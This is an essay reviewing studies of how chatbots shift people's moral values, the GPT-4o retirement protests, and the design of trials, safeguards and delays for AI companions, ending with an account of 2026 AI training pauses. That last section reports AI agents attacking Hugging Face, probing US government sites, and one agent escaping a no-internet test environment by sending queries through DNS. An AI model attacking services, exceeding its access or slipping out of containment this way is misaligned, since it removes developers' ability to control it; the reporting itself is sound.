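Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, asked 124 people to judge 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later the participants discussed the dilemmas with one of two chatbots, and two weeks after that they judged them alone again. One chatbot argued from moral rules and the other from whatever would do the most good. People moved towards the principles their chatbot had argued from. Immediately after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in how far they favoured rules and by 0.98 in how far they favoured good consequences. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73.

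These are large effects on general moral leanings, which are closer to values than single opinions are. But participants answered the same dilemmas each time, so some may just have remembered what they decided with the chatbot. However, a second experiment found that the chatbots also affected people's views on contested public policies. A follow-up a year later with new dilemmas would be a stronger test.

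*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 53 young adults in Hong Kong rated the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative. They then discussed four cases with a chatbot that covertly tried to change their ratings and four with a neutral one. When the first chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 on a nine-point scale, and was 6.8 after two weeks. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 after two weeks. Ratings of the cases discussed with the neutral chatbot hardly changed.

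These results are harder to interpret because the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, arguing for leniency if their first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people repeat them, even without a chatbot. The neutral cases averaged close to the middle from the start, so their stability does not rule out this explanation, although Teng and colleagues report that further analyses do. Participants' views about how severely to punish the wrongdoers changed much less consistently, whereas someone who had adopted a new moral standard would probably have changed those views too.

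Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found that people trusted human advisers more than AI, but that AI persuaded them just as much. The AI's advice was no more persuasive with good reasons than with none, although absurd reasons could make it less persuasive. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports a similar gap between trust and influence among 6,896 people in 12 countries. If people accept a verdict without needing a reason, the change in their judgement is hard to call moral learning, even if the verdict is right.

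### People who ask AI to judge for them

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI to classify 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. In some, users left value judgements to Claude. They asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulative. Claude gave a confident verdict instead of helping them work out what they thought, and they rarely disagreed with it.

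In between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations, there was a severe problem, with the user systematically leaving moral judgements to the chatbot. Milder problems were more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% of which had at least a moderate potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions.

In this sample, Sharma and colleagues found no clear case of a user actually making a value judgement that conflicted with their own values. But they could detect one only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation. A woman who regrets a message that Claude wrote for her may come back and complain, but she may have no complaint if her values have changed.

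Users gave higher than average ratings to conversations with the potential to distort their judgement. They gave well below average ratings when they showed signs of having acted or judged against their own values, often with regret. Training a chatbot on these ratings could therefore reward it for giving verdicts that users do not regret accepting. However, when Sharma and colleagues tested a model that scores replies during training, it neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged such answers.

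### Attitudes before and after regular use

The most relevant studies would follow people from before they used AI until long afterwards and record the standards they used to judge it. Few such studies exist, and nobody has yet grown up with today's chatbots.

*Tailored to you* (2026) comes closest. Participants rated what was acceptable for people in general before and after a period of chatbot use, so the questions measured norms, not just satisfaction with a product. Average agreement that people may share intimate information with AI rose by 0.74 points on the rating scale. The increase was 0.47 for seeking friendship from chatbots, 0.45 for seeking care and 0.17 for seeking advice. Part of the rise could reflect changes in society at large during the study. People whose chatbot remembered them ended up less accepting of chatbot advice and care than the control group, so more personal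 treatment did not always increase acceptance.

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people talked to an AI every day for 28 days. The share who would rather discuss personal matters with an AI than with a person rose from 25.4% to 31.9%. The researchers assigned the topics, and this share barely changed among people assigned impersonal ones, which suggests that the personal conversations caused the increase. This is a change in preference, though, and someone can prefer to tell an AI about a quarrel without valuing friendship any less.

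*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) compared active users with a group that kept to its usual level of use. Attachment to AI rose by about 61% among the active users and did not change significantly in the other group. The active users also came to see AI as more empathetic.

Some changes in attitude are probably just learning. In *What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?* (2026), 60% of the language learners were sceptical or unsure about AI at first. After practising with it, 67% said they liked the experience and 82% agreed that it could be useful for speaking practice. They already wanted to speak better and had found something that might help, much as someone who tries durian may discover that they like it.

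### The protests over GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, with GPT-5. So many users protested that the company temporarily brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. In early 2026 OpenAI announced that it would end developers' access to the model in February. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), users described GPT-4o as a companion or a substitute for a therapist and called its successors cold. A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) said they had cried all morning.

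GPT-4o seems to have led people to value it by giving them a kind of company that had not existed before, and some of them then campaigned to keep the model. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) classified about 57,000 posts from the campaign and found that roughly a tenth concerned users' rights and the governance of AI, so some users had gone from missing the model to making political demands about it.

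*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts and found signs of emotional attachment in 402 of them, or 27%. Other users complained that the change had disrupted their work or taken away their choice of model, as customers might after losing any tool they rely on. People who post in a campaign are probably more attached than most of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users. The posts also do not show what their writers wanted before they used GPT-4o. A lonely man who had always wanted someone to talk to could come to love it without his values changing.

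### Selection or change

That man is an example of selection, in which people who already want what AI offers are the ones who take it up. Suppose a survey finds that 60% of people with AI companions, but only 20% of people without them, think an AI is a suitable confidant. Companions might have changed their users' minds, but selection alone could also explain the gap.

Researchers could separate the effect of AI companions from other changes in society by offering companions at random. Suppose they recruit 2,000 adults who have never had one, 30% of whom think an AI is a suitable confidant, and offer a free companion to half of them. Two years later, 42% of those who received the offer think so, compared with 34% of those who didn't. The 4-point rise among people who got no offer reflects the other changes, so the offer accounts for 8 points of the 12-point rise among those who did.

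Some people will turn the offer down, and some of the others will buy a companion themselves. If 60% of the first group and 10% of the second end up using one, the effect on people who used a companion because of the offer is:

8 ÷ (0.6 − 0.1) = 16 points

The calculation has to include the people who refused, because leaving them out would reintroduce selection bias. It also assumes that the offer affects only the people who take up a companion because of it. That may be false if people's standards depend on what their neighbours do, so it might be better to choose whole towns at random, much as the Brazilian television study compared whole areas.

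As with Paul and Healy's economics students, the 16 points could include both learning and a change in values. The researchers could separate the two by asking, for example, whether companions give useful advice and whether it is a loss to have no human friend to confide in. If only the answers to the first question changed, users had probably learned something about companions. Their values had probably changed too if fewer of them thought it was a loss.

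## Trials, reversible steps and delay

A country could run a randomised trial of AI companions before deciding about them, and advice from several philosophers lends some support to this. Ullmann-Margalit advised people facing a big decision to make the break with their old life as small as they can and to keep a way back. Blackford similarly recommends that societies considering radical enhancement start with moderate enhancements and stop regularly to take stock. Since nobody can list all the risks in advance, he thinks they should also limit how bad the worst result could be, judged by their current values. For example, he thinks enhancement should not weaken people's empathy for each other, which he assumes we all value now.

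Blackford compares this work to building a medieval cathedral, which no single generation could finish. But the masons' grandchildren still wanted a cathedral, whereas the earlier steps with a technology may change what its later reviewers want.

### A trial that wins people over

Suppose that, by present values, AI companions are equally likely to be worth +10 or −20 to the country, and declining them is worth 0. Adopting them straight away is worth:

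0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−20) = −5

The country should therefore decline. But suppose it can first run a trial that costs 1 and shows which case it is in. It would then adopt companions only in the good case, so the trial is worth:

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 − 1 = 4

This assumes that people judge the results by the values they had at the start. They may not, because families in the trial may grow fond of their companions and persuade their neighbours. Call *q* the probability that, in the bad case, the trial wins people over and the country adopts companions anyway. The trial is then worth:

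0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × *q* × (−20) − 1 = 4 − 10*q*

The trial is better than declining outright only if *q* is below 0.4. If *q* is 0.6, the trial is worth −2, and the country would do better not to run it, even though it provides accurate information.

The formula scores everything by present values, so every such change of mind counts as a loss. Someone who thinks living with companions might teach people something about friendship would count some of these changes as gains, and could accept a higher *q*.

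A small trial should keep *q* low, since 2,000 families in a country of 50 million will not shift public opinion much. But it cannot show what happens to a child when nearly all her classmates have companions, which may cause much of the harm. A trial in whole towns could show this, but it would also turn the residents into supporters. Trials therefore don't fully avoid the Collingridge dilemma, that people learn a technology's effects only once it is hard to control.

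### Safeguards and what they cost

Each reduction of 0.1 in *q* adds 1 to the value of the trial. A safeguard that lowers *q* from 0.5 to 0.2 therefore raises the trial's value from −1 to 2, so the country should accept drawbacks of up to 2 from the safeguard. If the drawbacks are larger, it would do better to decline companions without a trial.

The easiest safeguard is probably to record the criteria for success before any family receives a companion. Legislators might agree, for instance, to count the trial as a failure if children's time with friends falls by more than a quarter. Anyone who later wants to approve companions despite such a fall will have to admit that they are changing the standard.

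But legislators have to choose the criteria when they know least. In *Value Change and Technological Design*, Van Der Weij, Steinert and colleagues (2023) give the example of wind turbines, which engineers designed mainly for sustainability. Researchers later found that the noise could disturb people living nearby and harm their health. Criteria recorded at the start might well have left out noise.

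Recorded criteria can also fail because words change meaning, as when a child counts a companion as "someone to talk to", or because a later parliament ignores the criteria. A reasonable compromise would let later legislators depart from the criteria if they publish their reasons. The first legislators would probably have accepted turbine noise as a reason if they had known about it, but they would not have accepted that people no longer care how much time children spend together. Publishing the reasons would make it easier to tell new information from a change in values.

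Van Der Weij and colleagues also recommend monitoring values throughout a technology's life. Designers could use large surveys such as the World Values Survey, or ValueMonitor, a tool that traces values in written sources even if the texts don't name them. Monitoring could show that people care less about friendship than they used to, but it couldn't show whether they are right to care less.

A second safeguard is to keep some communities without the technology. The Amish let one household try a device while its neighbours watch, and a country could do the reverse by leaving a few towns without companions for 20 years. People there could still notice losses that everyone else had stopped noticing. But if companions turn out to be good, the children in those towns will have missed out. Towns that volunteer will probably be unusual, and if the government chooses them, it imposes a childhood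 without companions on people who may not want it. The comparison may also fail because children can reach companions on their phones, or because residents come to value human company more in reaction to their neighbours.

The country could also give the final review to people who do not use companions. They have no attachment to protect, but they also lack first-hand knowledge of what they are judging, and they may reject companions even in the good case. If they do this with probability *p*, the trial is worth:

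0.5 × (1 − *p*) × 10 − 10*q* − 1 = 4 − 5*p* − 10*q*

Suppose ordinary voters would never reject companions in the good case but have a *q* of 0.5. The trial is then worth −1. If non-users with a *q* of 0.1 and a *p* of 0.4 judge it instead, it is worth 1, so they are the better judges. If their *p* rises to 0.6, the trial is worth 0. A panel with equal numbers of users and non-users might reduce both errors, especially if each side has to explain its verdict to the other. But in a country where almost everyone talks to AI, non-users may be hard to find and unusual in other ways.

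Permission for companions could also expire unless supporters win a second vote. The British Parliament did something like this in 1965, when it abolished hanging for murder for five years. The old law would have returned in 1970 if both houses had not voted in December 1969 to make abolition permanent. Most of the public still supported the death penalty, so the second vote did not simply reflect a population that had got used to living without it.

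By the time of the second vote on companions, millions of children would already love them. The protests over GPT-4o suggest how parents and children might react to losing them. An expiry date is therefore weakest when *q* is high, which is when the country most needs it. Renewal can also become the normal outcome. In 2006 the US Congress made permanent 14 of the 16 Patriot Act surveillance powers that were due to expire.

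The remaining safeguard is to design the technology so that people can alter it when their values change. Van Der Weij and colleagues distinguish adaptable design, which lets people change the product itself, from flexibility in use, which lets them use the same product differently. For example, people can turn down a manual thermostat if they come to care more about saving energy. A companion might likewise have a setting in which it encourages children to take their worries to a friend. Such settings cost money to build and maintain, and they don't help if nobody wants to use them any more. A manufacturer can also use an adaptable design to make companions harder to give up.

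Van Der Weij and colleagues' third strategy is value robustness. Designers list several sets of values that people might come to hold, and look for a design that is good enough by all of them. Van Der Weij and colleagues suggest choosing the design with the best average score, but that design may not be good enough by every set. Suppose one companion scores 7 by both present and later values, and another scores 10 by later values but only 5 by present ones. The second has the higher average, 7.5, but today's parents might not consider a 5 good enough. Making a design robust can also make it harder to adapt, so designers may have to trade some of one for the other.

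### The reversal test

Reviewers who reject a technology may simply prefer the life they are used to. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to detect this status quo bias in *The Reversal Test* (2006), an article about enhancing human intelligence. They cite an experiment in which researchers gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar at random, then offered to swap it for the other. About 90% kept what they had.

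The test applies to anything that can increase or decrease. People who think an increase would be bad should consider whether a decrease would also be bad. If they think so, they need to explain why the present amount is better than more or less. If they can't, status quo bias is a likely explanation of their view. For example, many people oppose raising human intelligence and would also oppose lowering it, but it would be a surprising coincidence if people already had exactly the right amount.

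Suppose children spend 12 hours a week with friends, and companions would reduce this to 6. A parent who objects can consider whether 18 hours would also be worse than 12. Many parents would welcome 18, so they don't object because they are attached to the present amount. A parent who thinks 12 hours is ideal needs a reason, but may have a good one, such as the time children need for sleep and homework.

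The test is less useful if people's values adapt to whatever they have. Thirty years after the country adopts companions, adults who grew up spending 6 hours a week with friends may think 12 would be exhausting and 3 would be lonely. Each generation then thinks its own amount is best because growing up with that amount helped form its standard. The test gives us a reason to distrust both generations' judgements but no reason to prefer one over the other.

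Bostrom and Ord also describe a double reversal test. In their example, a chemical in the water supply is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and a gene therapy could permanently raise it by the same amount. Most people would accept the therapy to stay as they are. Years later the chemical disappears, leaving people more intelligent than they originally were. If we would not want to reverse the therapy then, we have a strong reason to favour raising intelligence even if there had never been a chemical.

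A similar story about companions might begin with an epidemic that closes schools for five years. The government gives every child a companion to talk to, and then the schools reopen. Readers who would let the children keep their companions have some reason to favour companions now. But taking away a companion that a child loves causes pain that withholding one from the start does not, and Bostrom and Ord accept that such transition costs can matter.

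Readers can answer this question with their present values because the epidemic is imaginary. If a country had a real one, the families answering would already have lived with companions for five years. Their wish to keep the companions might be the change in values that people had worried about beforehand.

### The long reflection

Ord proposes delay on the largest scale in *The Precipice* (2020). He thinks humanity should first protect itself from catastrophes that could destroy its future, and then hold a "long reflection" on what kind of future would be best. He guesses that it would be worth spending centuries on this before making major irreversible changes. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill doubts that a long reflection will happen, but treats it as an ideal that people can try to approach. The reflection is meant to give people time to find out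 what their idealised values are before anyone acts on less considered ones.

One objection is that values would drift during the delay. Nobody who agreed to a reflection lasting 300 years would live to see it end. The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2021 that preventing all irreversible change in a society for centuries would itself change people's attitudes, including their attitudes to change. People who grew up under such a rule might come to value stability for its own sake and never want the reflection to end.

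This objection shows that delay does not preserve present values, but Ord wants those values to improve through argument rather than stay the same. Values that change while people debate them openly seem more likely to reflect moral learning than values that change because people use a popular product, though open debate can also lead people astray.

Another objection is that delay harms people the technology would have helped. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, although the essay argues for slowing AI down.

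The trial example left out this cost. Suppose the +10 or −20 builds up evenly over the next 20 years, and the trial takes ten of them. Only half of the benefit or harm is then left, and the trial is worth:

0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × *q* × (−10) − 1 = 1.5 − 5*q*

Even if the trial wins nobody over, it is worth 1.5 instead of 4, and the country should now run it only if *q* is below 0.3.

Ord would hold back only irreversible changes, so ordinary medical research could continue during a long reflection. This is a good reply for vaccines but a weaker one for advanced AI, because the systems that might find cures could also change people's values.

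Somebody would also have to enforce the delay. Hanson points out that people's many small choices can add up within decades to changes that are practically irreversible. Preventing this everywhere for centuries would take something close to a world government, which could use its power to lock in the values it preferred. MacAskill recognises the paradox that people may have to lock in some institutions and ideas to stop anyone from locking in much more.

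Enforcement is already a problem over much shorter periods. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. They said competition puts every company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, Anthropic thinks a pause could hold only if the leading developers took part and could credibly show that they had slowed down.

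### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some training in 2026, which gives some evidence of what short delays can achieve. OpenAI first paused for two weeks in late July, after hundreds of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, attacked the AI company Hugging Face. It then tightened the closed environments in which it tests unreleased models. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that these changes were not enough. On 20 September an agent that was supposed to have no internet access sent queries to a public chatbot through the service that translates web addresses into numerical ones.

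OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. The second halt therefore lasted at most 11 days and produced specific repairs. The first halt had also produced repairs, but an agent got past them within weeks of their announcement. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects to pause again as other problems emerge.

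Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic put off pretraining its next model, the first main stage of training, by at least six weeks. The delay, which no incident prompted, was meant to give the company time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable models.

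The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has estimated how much time such measures would gain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives these median figures, which assume that developers would keep to the waiting periods throughout:

| Measure | What it would put back | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
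| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months |
| 60–90-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 3.5–5 months |

By this estimate, stopping one activity for 42 days delays the result by only about 5% to 7% of that time, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) calculate that a 60-day waiting period would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by about four months. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result is not independent confirmation. All these figures are uncertain, but they suggest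 that the length of a pause is a poor guide to how much time society gains.

Outsiders also find it hard to tell whether a pause is real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and was moving on to the next stage anyway. Another replied that if so, somebody inside the company would probably expose it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that developers need predictable pacing that others can verify and must use the extra time to put serious safeguards in place.

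The purpose of these pauses was safety and security, so engineers looked for flaws while the public went on using the models the companies had already released. None of the pauses gave society time to reflect on its values. If the released models were changing people's standards, a pause in training the next ones did not stop that change.

Reflection on values would take far longer than six weeks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown, because he thinks making the risk very small will take many years. A country that only wants to hear from adults who grew up with AI companions could, on its own, keep companions out for 20 years, since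 it would lose little if children elsewhere had them. But it would need its rivals to agree if it wanted to delay the underlying AI for that long.
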